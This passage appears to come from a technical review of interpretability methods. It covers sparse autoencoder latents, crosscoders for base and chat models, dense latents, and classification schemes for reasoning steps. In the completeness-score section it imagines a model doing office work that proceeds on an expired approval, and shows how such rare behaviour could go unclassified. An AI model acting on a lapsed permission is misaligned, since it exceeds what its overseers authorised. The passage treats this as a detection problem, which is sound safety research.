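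Some other latents fired on more of the snippets. One fired on every snippet about tourist attractions rated 9 or above. For neuroscience, the most sensitive latent seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, and for transit the researchers couldn't work out what the most sensitive latent represented. Different groups of latents were active on different kinds of snippets, so several latents may together cover a concept that no single latent covers. But the researchers could not account for all the clear instances with latents they understood. They suggested that, in the worst case, Olah's "dark matter" is part of the reason. They presented these results as preliminary, and the results covered only three concepts.

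Low sensitivity matters most when someone infers that a concept is absent because its latent doesn't fire. If a latent fires on 30% of the texts that contain its concept, and on no others, then its not firing is weak evidence of absence. It lowers the probability that the concept is present from 50% to only 41%, by the same formula as for an empty search.

A specific label can still be too broad in one respect and too narrow in another if it is based only on the strongest examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is usually responding to something unrelated to the bridge, because it often fires weakly.

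### Different seeds, different dictionaries

All these tests compare a dictionary with some list of features. If the model has one true list, two SAEs trained in the same way should at least find overlapping parts of it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, the number that fixes their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

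Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Overlap rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew. If larger dictionaries were converging on a complete list of features, we would hope for overlap to rise with dictionary size.

Training more SAEs didn't resolve the disagreement. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in each SAE, or about 11,500, had no match in any of the other eight. Across all nine, that is over 100,000 unmatched latents, more than three times as many latents as one SAE contains. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that falls to zero.

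Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningless, but some did not. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on something else.

This could mean that each SAE draws a partly random sample from a list of real features much longer than the dictionary, so every run misses many of them. It could also mean that no such list exists and each SAE divides up the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the second reading. They recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

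In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the second reading is right for at least some latents. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

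The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and deleting four times as many of them did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than deleting stable ones. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared from run to run, but the region of activation space they occupied did. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial example, placing 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and squeezing 20 others into a plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time. Within the plane, the latents' directions differed between runs, and a given latent reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

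The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example. The unstable latents effectively span about 60% of the dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A region that large is much bigger than a plane, and we would expect some overlap between runs anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

The result from Gerasimov and colleagues also seems to conflict with that of Delisle and Tan, who found that the latents with the *most* effect on GPT-2's predictions were the least stable. This may be because Gerasimov and colleagues rescaled the activations before training, which often avoids this instability.

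If SAEs only choose different directions within the same region, a feature that lacks a latent in one run may still be recoverable from a combination of latents. If each run instead samples from a longer list of features, the feature may be missing from that dictionary, and the obvious remedy is to search several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the latents that recur in most runs, and these reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. This is a sensible way to get a dependable dictionary, but it favours latents that fire often, so anyone looking for a rare feature would do better to keep the latents that appeared in only one run.

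## "Other" and "uninterpretable" classes among latents

Researchers usually want to know what kinds of latents a dictionary contains, so they label the latents, sort the labels into types and report how common each type is. Some latents fit no type, and others can't be labelled. Studies put these in a class called "other", "uninterpretable" or "uncategorized", or leave them out. They are easier to study than missing features because anyone can inspect them, but they affect every percentage reported for the remaining latents.

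### How a leftover class distorts a count

If a study leaves a share *r* of the latents unclassified and a share *p* of the rest are of some type, the type's true share of the dictionary can lie anywhere between

*p*(1 − *r*) and *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*.

This range was tolerable for Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, where *r* was about 11%, but its width always equals *r*, so a larger *r* makes it wider. If *r* is 40% and *p* is 30%, the annotators classify 60 of every 100 latents and find 18 of the type. Anywhere from 0 to 40 of the others could also be of that type, so the true share lies between 18% and 58%. A larger random sample of latents reduces the sampling error but doesn't narrow this range unless the annotators also classify a larger share of the sample.

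A study can hide the range by dropping the leftovers from the denominator and reporting the share as 18 out of 60, or 30%. That figure is correct only if the type is as common among the leftovers as among the classified latents. If its share among the leftovers is *q*, the reported figure is too high by *r*(*p* − *q*), or too low if *q* is larger than *p*. If *q* is 60%, for example, the true share is 42%. There is seldom a good reason to expect *q* to equal *p*, because latents are usually left over when they are hard to label, and some types are harder to label than others. Reporting the share as 18 out of 100 is also a problem, since it is correct only if *q* is zero.

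Dropping unclassified latents can also distort comparisons between layers or models. If annotators classify 60 of 100 latents in an early layer and 40 of 100 in a middle layer, and find 18 syntax latents in each, the share of syntax latents among those classified rises from 30% to 45%, even though both layers have the same number.

The size of the leftover class also depends on whether one counts latents or weighs them by activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a latent's dominance on an input as its activity divided by the total activity of all latents. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fire most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity on an input, and for over 30% in some SAEs. Ten latents are 0.06% of a dictionary of 16,000, so a random sample of 200 would miss all ten about 88% of the time. Zhang and Wang also found that in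 some SAEs the most dominant latents are harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicate one another. In such an SAE, a leftover class that is a small share of the latents may account for a much larger share of the activity.

### Unnamed gaps and false classes in crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Researchers use it to find out how fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text-predicting base model into a chat model, changes what the model represents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. Each latent in their crosscoders has a single activity *f* on a given token but two directions, **d**_base and **d**_chat, which rebuild the activations of the two models. If only the chat model represents a concept,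 the latent's base direction should shrink to nothing. They therefore sort latents by a score that Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic had introduced in 2024:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖**d**_chat‖ − ‖**d**_base‖) / max(‖**d**_chat‖, ‖**d**_base‖)].

Three ranges of this score have names. Rearranging the formula shows what the ranges mean for the lengths of the two directions.

| Score Δ | Class | Lengths of the two directions |
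|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Base-only | Chat direction at most 20% as long as base |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | None | Chat direction 20% to 80% as long as base |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Shared | Shorter direction at least 80% as long as the longer |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | None | Base direction 20% to 80% as long as chat |
| 0.9 to 1 | Chat-only | Base direction at most 20% as long as chat |

The unnamed gaps cover 60% of the scale. A latent whose direction doubled in length during fine-tuning scores 0.75 and belongs to no class. Yet many researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly adjusts concepts the base model already had, and to test this one would examine the latents that became moderately stronger or weaker. The gaps may also contain some ordinary shared latents. Minder and colleagues note that the chat model's activations are longer overall, which pushes every score upwards. If they were 25% longer, a latent that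 mattered equally to both models would score 0.6, at the upper edge of the shared class.

#### How a shared concept becomes "chat-only"

With the original training method, 3,176 latents fell into the chat-only class. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the training loss can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that both models represent, so the classes may be less natural than the three clear peaks in the scores suggested.

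One of them is Complete Shrinkage. The loss includes a penalty proportional to *f*(‖**d**_base‖ + ‖**d**_chat‖), which applies to each model's share of the latent separately. As with an ordinary SAE, the best output for a concept of strength *v* is *v* − *λ*/2, or zero if *v* is below *λ*/2. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and *λ* is 0.6. The latent then contributes 0.7 to the chat reconstruction and nothing to the base reconstruction. It gets the maximum score of 1 and counts as chat-only, while the base model's 0.3 goes into the error vector. So reconstruction error can cause even latents that are in the dictionary to be misclassified.

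The other is Latent Decoupling. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 and an activation of 1 incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together can produce the same reconstruction, with a penalty of *λ* each. Because the loss is the same for both solutions, a single shared concept can appear in the results as one concept that fine-tuning created and another that it destroyed.

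#### Latent Scaling and a different loss

To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues ignore the latent's base direction and ask how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations **h**_base. For each latent they find the multiplier *β*_base that minimises

Σ ‖*β* *f*(*x*) **d**_chat − **h**_base(*x*)‖²,

where the sum runs over a large set of inputs *x*. They find *β*_chat in the same way and take the ratio *β*_base/*β*_chat, a method they call Latent Scaling. A latent for a concept that is new to the chat model should have a ratio near 0, and a concept equally present in both models should give a ratio near 1. In the example with strengths of 1 and 0.3, the ratio is 0.3, which exposes the latent even though its base direction has vanished.

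They then split the base activation into its reconstruction and its error vector and calculate a ratio for each. A high ratio for the error vector indicates Complete Shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates that other latents represent the concept. They accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 latents did not meet these thresholds. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared latents. Some chat-only latents pointed in exactly the same direction as a base-only latent.

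BatchTopK training avoids most of this. It keeps a fixed number of the largest latent activations across a batch of inputs and does not penalise the length of a latent's directions, so it doesn't force a weak base direction to zero. A decoupled pair would also take up two of the activations kept, where a shared latent would take up one. In a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100, most of the chat-only latents passed both tests. Many respond to recognisable situations, such as a user stating something false or asking about the model's own feelings, and 40% fire mainly on the markers that structure a chat.

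Minder and colleagues also tested which latents affect behaviour. They added latents' contributions to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by Δ and added either the top or the bottom half. Near the start of a response, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. In the older crosscoder, a high Δ did not identify the more influential latents, whereas Latent Scaling did. The three clear peaks were therefore mostly a product of the loss, so distinct peaks in a histogram are weak evidence that the classes are real.

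Even a clean class of chat-only latents leaves out much of what fine-tuning changed. Adding all the latents' chat contributions reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses. Using the chat model's error vector instead reduced it slightly more, but did much worse than the latents near the start of a response. The crosscoder also can't distinguish between a concept that is new to the chat model and an old one that now fires in different places.

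### Dense latents

Researchers design SAEs to produce latents that fire rarely, but some latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. The texts that activate such a latent have little visibly in common, and many researchers suspected that these latents were a by-product of training. Some proposed extra penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens.

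#### Removing the subspace and training again

To test this, they took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had many, but it had almost none. As a control, they deleted the subspace spanned by an equally large set of latents that were not dense, and dense latents appeared again. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and training an ordinary SAE for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

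So the density comes from the activations. The test doesn't show that the dense directions mean anything, because a subspace of noise present on every token would give the same result. Ruling that out requires finding out what the latents do.

Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs two to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues multiplied the similarity of two latents' encoder weights by the similarity of their decoder weights, which gives a value near 1 for an opposite pair. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a value above 0.9. Someone who labels one latent at a time sees only half of such a quantity, which probably makes these latents seem harder to interpret than they are.

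#### What the dense class contained

Sun and colleagues then looked for roles and found six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Pushing the activation towards one latent of a pair moves the continuation towards its topic |
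| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing some of them changes the entropy of the predictions, that is, how spread out they are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the *next* token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word type predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance |
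| PCA | The direction with the most variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component |

An annotator who looks for a common theme in the texts on which a latent fires would fail to label many of these latents. An alphabet latent is about the next word. A context-binding latent may follow a casino in one news story and a health-care plan in another, so no single label fits it. Sun and colleagues asked a language model which latent in a pair a steered continuation resembled more. The model couldn't decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the comparison examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues concede that a context-binding latent might instead represent some general property that is hard to put into words.

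Nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25. Sun and colleagues identified this class by location, as the latents whose encoder weights have more than 20% of their length in the ten directions to which the model's output layer responds least. One pair closely follows the entropy of the output, and removing one of its directions changes that entropy. Freezing the scaling step that normally follows makes the change much smaller, which suggests the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through that step. Other latents in the class have almost no effect on entropy, and nobody knows what they do. The PCA latents likewise have a class but no known meaning. Assigning a latent to a class can therefore remove it from the remainder without explaining it.

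Sun and colleagues write that they have explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features. With *r* above one half, anywhere from a minority to all of the dense latents could have a function. Their results still refute the view that the whole class is noise, at least in Gemma 2 2B, where they did most of their work. A penalty that eliminates dense latents would have removed position tracking and confidence adjustment from the dictionary, though the model would still have used both.

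### What "uninterpretable" describes

An annotator who gives up on a latent has learned that the attempt failed, which could be due to the latent, to the annotator or to the way the study presented the evidence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an unusually careful attempt to separate these. Its annotators labelled about 6,600 latents from three vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small patches. They used three leftover classes:

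- "Miscellaneous" latents respond to something clearly recognisable that fits none of the named types.
- "Polysemantic" latents respond to several distinct groups of images or patches.
- "Uninterpretable" latents respond to nothing that the annotators could identify.

A single "other" class would mix gaps in the taxonomy with faults in the dictionary and failures to understand. The study also found that latents in early layers seemed uninterpretable when annotators saw the whole images that activated them most, but once annotators saw the individual patches, most of these latents turned out to detect simple things like a colour or an L-shaped corner. Latents in the middle layers remained harder to interpret. According to the study, they often represent abstract things, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point, that take people considerable effort to recognise.

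In other studies, it is hard to tell what happened to the leftover class. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, studied why language models see connections between unrelated events. They sorted latents into 17 categories and measured how each category's activity changed when a prompt warned the model against such errors. They instructed annotators to write "Uncategorized" when the evidence supported no single interpretation, but their table of category definitions omits this label. In one task, three categories (positive behaviours, negative behaviours and details of the scenario) accounted for 73% of Gemma's activity. If that is a share of categorised activity only, and a fifth of all activity is uncategorised (an invented figure), their share of all activity is between 58% and 78%, depending on how much of the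 uncategorised activity belongs to them.

Two experts assigned the categories and agreed on 84.2% of the latents. Mai and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but both experts had seen the same suggestions from GPT-4o, which may have made their answers more similar.

#### Three experts and 16,384 latents

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied failures of labelling directly, using a program of the same name that helps a person inspect latents and decide why a label failed. Kim and colleagues applied it to all 16,384 latents of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models wrote a label for each latent, and each label received three automatic scores. Three experts then worked through the latents separately. They first looked for pairs that split a concept arbitrarily, then judged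 whether the labels fitted, and finally decided what had gone wrong where they didn't. A classifier trained on each expert's decisions extended them to the remaining latents.

| Category | Source of the failure | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | None | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation: the examples have no coherent pattern | SAE | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
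| Missed context: the labels omit a shared topic or tone | Labelling model | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed syntax: the labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | Labelling model | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Incoherent splitting: two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | SAE | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Noisy activation makes up 84% to 89% of the failures. Taken at face value, these counts mean that "uninterpretable" mostly describes the latent itself, so better labelling would help little. Kim and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend retraining the SAE instead of improving the prompts for the labelling models.

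The counts are much less reliable than they look. Each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 latents, about 0.6% of the dictionary, and the classifier categorized the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 latents that one of them had labelled more slowly with help from a language model. The experts' own decisions had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The classifier may do better on other latents, because DECODE picks ambiguous latents for people to inspect and the 233 therefore include many hard cases. Still, the count of missed syntax differs by a factor of 17 between experts, which makes it useless as an estimate.

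Pairs of experts agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained latents from noisy ones, and this boundary determines the size of the leftover class. Their similar totals for noisy activation are therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

When Kim and colleagues assigned categories from automatic scores alone, they recovered only 10% of the noisy latents and classed 58% of them as well-explained. The experts recovered 67% to 87% of the noisy latents, but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the scores. Relying on scores will probably make a study's residual category too small, while relying on a strict expert may make it too large.

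One latent shows how hard it can be to tell whether a latent is noisy or a tired reader has missed its pattern. The second expert read the suggested label "missing", found few matches in the examples and rejected it. Later, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well-explained. Kim and colleagues regard this as anchoring, in which a suggestion biases a judgement, but the suggestion could equally have helped the expert see a real pattern. One could settle the matter by writing new sentences about missing things and checking whether the latent fires, a function another expert requested.

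Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their five categories may not be exhaustive. Latents with several meanings, and latents that can be understood only through their effect on the output, may need a separate class from noisy activation. The alphabet latents in Gemma 2 2B can be understood only through their effect on the output, and an annotator who sees only examples of where they fire would probably call them noisy. So some of the roughly 7,000 latents classed as noisy may have a clear function that this method cannot show.

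### Readable latents from untrained networks

The interpretable class also has problems. If a label can score well on a latent from a network that has learned nothing, a good score doesn't show that the latent reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues examined this in the later version of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on versions with random weights. Some of these versions had the model's weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they replaced each token's input vector in the trained model with fresh noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

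They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them. They then gave Llama passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the label to judge whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably higher than the random one.

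Latents in the random networks mostly respond to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increases from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but in the random models it stays low throughout. A random network passes on much of the structure of its input, so an SAE can recover "this is the word *bank*" from it. The label for such a latent is correct, but it describes the text and not what training achieved.

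Random *dictionaries* can also score well on real models. The result for random networks shows that automated interpretation gives high scores to latents with simple triggers, which even an untrained network can have. Latents that reflect learned, abstract computation are probably harder to label, as they were in the middle layers of the vision transformers. The uninterpretable class may therefore contain more than its share of what researchers most want to understand. Nobody has measured this directly, but it is a reason to doubt the fourth premise, that what one is looking for is no more likely to be in the remainder than elsewhere.

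The scoring method can also fail on rare latents because, as Zhang and Wang point out, a test on randomly chosen text may contain no example of the latent firing. If a latent fires on 0.01% of tokens, there is about a 90% chance that it never fires in a test of 1,000 random tokens, in which case the test can't distinguish a good label from a bad one. Many evaluations avoid this by including passages on which the latent is known to fire.

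These studies suggest that "uninterpretable" describes the outcome of a particular attempt at interpretation. The artefacts in the older crosscoder were faults of the dictionary, and the latents they affected most did score lower in automated interpretation. The early vision latents became readable with a better display, and the alphabet latents became readable when researchers looked at the output. A leftover percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who labelled the latents, what they saw and how strict they were.

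### Neurons as the unit of analysis

SAEs became popular largely because individual neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Researchers have recently questioned how common this is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that neurons are mostly understandable. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

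Treating the two signs separately makes sense because, among the dense latents, an SAE used two opposite latents to represent one line. Anthropic's finding is also compatible with neurons that respond to several kinds of input. Academic citations and Korean text seldom occur on the same token, so if a neuron responds to both, the context may show which one activated it.

The main attraction of using neurons is that they are the model's own components, so they leave no reconstruction error. The unexplained part is instead in the neurons that have no single clear function. If these make up 10% of neurons and are as common in circuits as elsewhere, a circuit of 200 neurons, about the size that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement, would contain about 20 of them. In a chain of five randomly chosen neurons, all five would have a clear function only 59% of the time.

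As with latents, the 10% depends on who judges and how. In blind ratings for the vision transformer study, both the annotators and 16 non-experts found SAE latents more interpretable than neurons in every layer. A neuron with one *main* job may also do other things when it fires weakly, so some unexplained behavior could be within the 90%. Studying neurons instead of latents also doesn't solve the problem of missing features. If the model represents a lapsed permission as a pattern across many neurons, each with a clear job, a complete list of neurons and their jobs would not include it.

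## Completeness in taxonomies of reasoning behaviour

Other taxonomies sort what a model does instead of what its parts represent. Most recent ones cover thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An annotator, usually another language model, splits this text into sentences or short steps and assigns each one to a class such as planning or checking. Because these can be counted, the share left outside the named classes should be easy to report. Papers often omit it, and some schemes put every sentence in a named class.

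### Hand-made schemes and their leftover labels

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in a chain of reasoning matter most. They took 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, to ten hard maths problems from a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight classes. The prompt also offers a ninth label, "unknown", for sentences that fit no other class or are "purely stylistic or semantic".

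They quote shares for six classes: 32.7% for active computation, 20.1% for fact retrieval, 15.5% for plan generation, 14.0% for uncertainty management, 2.4% for problem setup and 0.7% for stating the final answer. These total 85.4%. If all the shares sum to 100%, result consolidation, self-checking and "unknown" make up the other 14.6%, so "unknown" alone is smaller than that. Their main comparison of importance shows only the five most common classes, so even a named class can be left out of the results if it is rare.

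A leftover class can be much larger when researchers have a narrower question. The annotation prompt in *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, has only three labels: "conjecture", "computation" and "other". "Other" covers explanations, setup, conclusions and any other type of reasoning. It would include most of the sentences that Bogdan and colleagues class as fact retrieval or plan generation, which make up over a third of their total. The three labels are reasonable for comparing guesses with calculations, but they would be a poor basis for describing how models reason in general.

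In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write free-form labels for 6,897 reasoning steps from two models, which produced 162 different labels for one model and 179 for the other. They then merged these by hand into 13 classes plus a placeholder called "Other". Merging a distinctive label into a broader class can hide a behaviour just as a leftover class can. It is also partly arbitrary. In their examples, the label "Confirmation" belongs to the class "Verification" for one model and to "Self-Talk" for the other.

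Belkhiter and colleagues support their use of 13 categories by citing an earlier study, which found that 10 to 20 categories represent reasoning mechanisms "reasonably well". That study learned its categories from activations and scored them for completeness.

### Classes learned from activations

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, object that hand-made schemes are subjective and may overlook subtle patterns. They wanted an understandable taxonomy whose classes overlap little and together cover the full range of reasoning steps without missing any significant pattern. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers nine thinking models.

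They had the models answer 12,102 exam questions, which produced 430,122 sentences of reasoning. For each sentence they averaged the activations at one layer, then trained TopK SAEs on these averages, with at most three latents active per sentence. The SAEs had only 5 to 50 latents, so they work as a clustering method in which each sentence belongs to the class of its most active latent. A language model read examples from each class and wrote a title and description for it. The ten classes for the smallest model include "Answer Declarations", "Arithmetic Computation" and "Legal Findings and Conclusions".

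To choose a layer and a dictionary size, they had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer three kinds of question.

| Score | What the judge does | How the answers become a score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Decides whether sentences from inside and outside a class match its description | Average F1 over the classes |
| Completeness | Rates from 0 to 10 how well a sentence fits the class it is in | Average rating, divided by 10 |
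| Independence | Rates from 0 to 10 how similar two classes are | Share of pairs that are distinct enough |

Venhoff and colleagues rescaled each of three scores so that the worst configuration tried for a model gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averaged them. A rescaled completeness of 1 therefore means only that no other configuration did better. If the raw values ran from 0.70 to 0.74, the taxonomy at 0.74 would get a 1. Larger dictionaries often scored well, but the researchers chose dictionaries of 5 to 15 latents, near the point where extra latents stopped adding much.

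### What the completeness score measures

For the completeness score, the judge sees one sentence and the description of one class. It can't answer "none of these" or pick a better class. If a sentence fits badly, the judge can only give it a low rating, which is then averaged with the others. The score therefore measures the judge's average confidence that sentences belong in the classes the SAE assigned them. It helps identify vague descriptions but provides very little evidence about whether a kind of reasoning is missing.

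Omitting a rare behaviour from a taxonomy barely lowers its completeness score. Suppose that, for the model that does office work and relies on a lapsed permission, 2 in every 1,000 sentences are like "The approval ran out on Friday, but I'll go ahead". With only 15 latents, the SAE doesn't use one for something so rare, and it puts these sentences under "stating given data". If the judge rates ordinary sentences 9 and these 2, the average falls from 9 to 8.986. If the judge rates these 8, because they do state a fact, the average is 8.998. Either way the completeness score is about 0.90, even though the taxonomy has no class for relying on a lapsed permission, which a safety researcher would want to know about.

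The combined score can even be higher when the taxonomy leaves the behaviour out. Giving it its own class would raise completeness by at most 0.0014. But 16 classes make 120 pairs, and if the judge rates just one pair as too similar, independence falls from 1 to 119/120, a loss of 0.0083. The taxonomy without the extra class then scores higher, unless consistency or the rescaling makes up the difference.

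Venhoff and colleagues checked the judges against human annotators. Agreement was moderate on the three taxonomy scores, at 0.45 to 0.52 (a kappa or a correlation, depending on the score). It was much higher on well-defined classes, and the disagreements were mostly about ambiguous ones. Sentences that fit no category are likely to be ambiguous, so the judges are probably least reliable on the sentences that matter most for completeness.

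Retraining one SAE with five different seeds recovered an average of 93% of its 15 latents, far more than the roughly 30% recovered in large SAEs. The classes are therefore reproducible but not necessarily complete, because five runs with room for only 15 classes will probably all leave out the same rare behaviours.

A better test would show the judge every class along with a "none of these" option, and report how often the judge chose that option. The score also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error. Fifteen latents can reconstruct only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions, so one could read the sentences with the largest error vectors to see whether they have anything in common.

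### Recovered performance as a test of coverage

Venhoff and colleagues' main experiment is a more demanding test of the classes. It checks whether a base model with no training in long reasoning can reason like a thinking model if someone activates the right kind of reasoning at the right moment.

They first ran the base model over text written by the thinking model and found the positions where its preferred next token differed from the one the thinking model had written. They gave each position the class of the SAE's most active latent. For each class they then learned a vector which, when added to the base model's activation, makes the thinking model's token more likely. At test time the base model writes the answer, the SAE picks a class from the thinking model's activations, and the experimenters add the corresponding vector. They call the result a hybrid model. If *A* is accuracy on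 a set of maths problems, then

gap recovered = (*A*_hybrid − *A*_base) / (*A*_thinking − *A*_base).

The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. For distilled models, which learn by imitating text from a stronger model, they recovered about 11%. (A simple average of the twelve separate results for distilled models is nearer 8.5%.)

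#### Two readings of the shortfall

Venhoff and colleagues take the high figure as evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use abilities it already had. By the same logic, the low figure would mean that distillation gives a model abilities the base model lacks, which no vector can bring out.

Another possible explanation is that the classes are incomplete. If distilled models reason in ways that fit none of the 5 to 15 classes, the hybrid would fail because it has no vector for the missing behaviour. However, the same procedure produced the classes for both groups and worked well for one of them. A general flaw in the procedure should have lowered the figures for both.

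This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't exclude a flaw that affects distilled models more. Each thinking model has its own SAE and its own classes, so coverage can differ between models, and there is some sign that it does. In the hybrid built from the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, one class, "Problem Restatement", accounts for 82% of the interventions on the MATH500 problem set and a second for another 17%, so this hybrid hardly tests the other classes. In the hybrid for a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, the three most common classes together account for 69%. The explanation isn't a lack of interventions, because the hybrids for distilled models received them on 12% to 24% of tokens, compared with 5% to 12% in the hybrids for models trained purely by reinforcement learning.

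The steering method also matters. An earlier version of the paper, which used a different prompt and a different way of learning and applying the vectors, reported that the hybrids for the two largest distilled models recovered 57% and 58% of the gap on MATH500. The later average was 11%, although the classes in both versions came from small SAEs on sentence activations. A low figure may therefore reflect a poor steering method rather than a category missing from the taxonomy or an ability the base model lacks.

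#### How much recovery needs the classes

High recovery is also weaker evidence of coverage than it looks. The earlier version added a bias vector that captures what is common across the thinking model's text, such as its use of the first person. It also tested what happens without the proper class vectors, using Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the thinking model. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

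| Intervention on the base model | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and class vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Bias vector and class vectors chosen by the SAE | 84.4% | 91% |

The bias vector recovers over half of the gap without a taxonomy. Applying the right class at the right time recovers about another third. That is a real contribution, but reading the 91% as the taxonomy's coverage would greatly overstate it. In the version with the 91% result, the thinking model also helped choose among candidate tokens, so part of the improvement may come from its choices. The final version learns only the class vectors and a small network that sets their strength.

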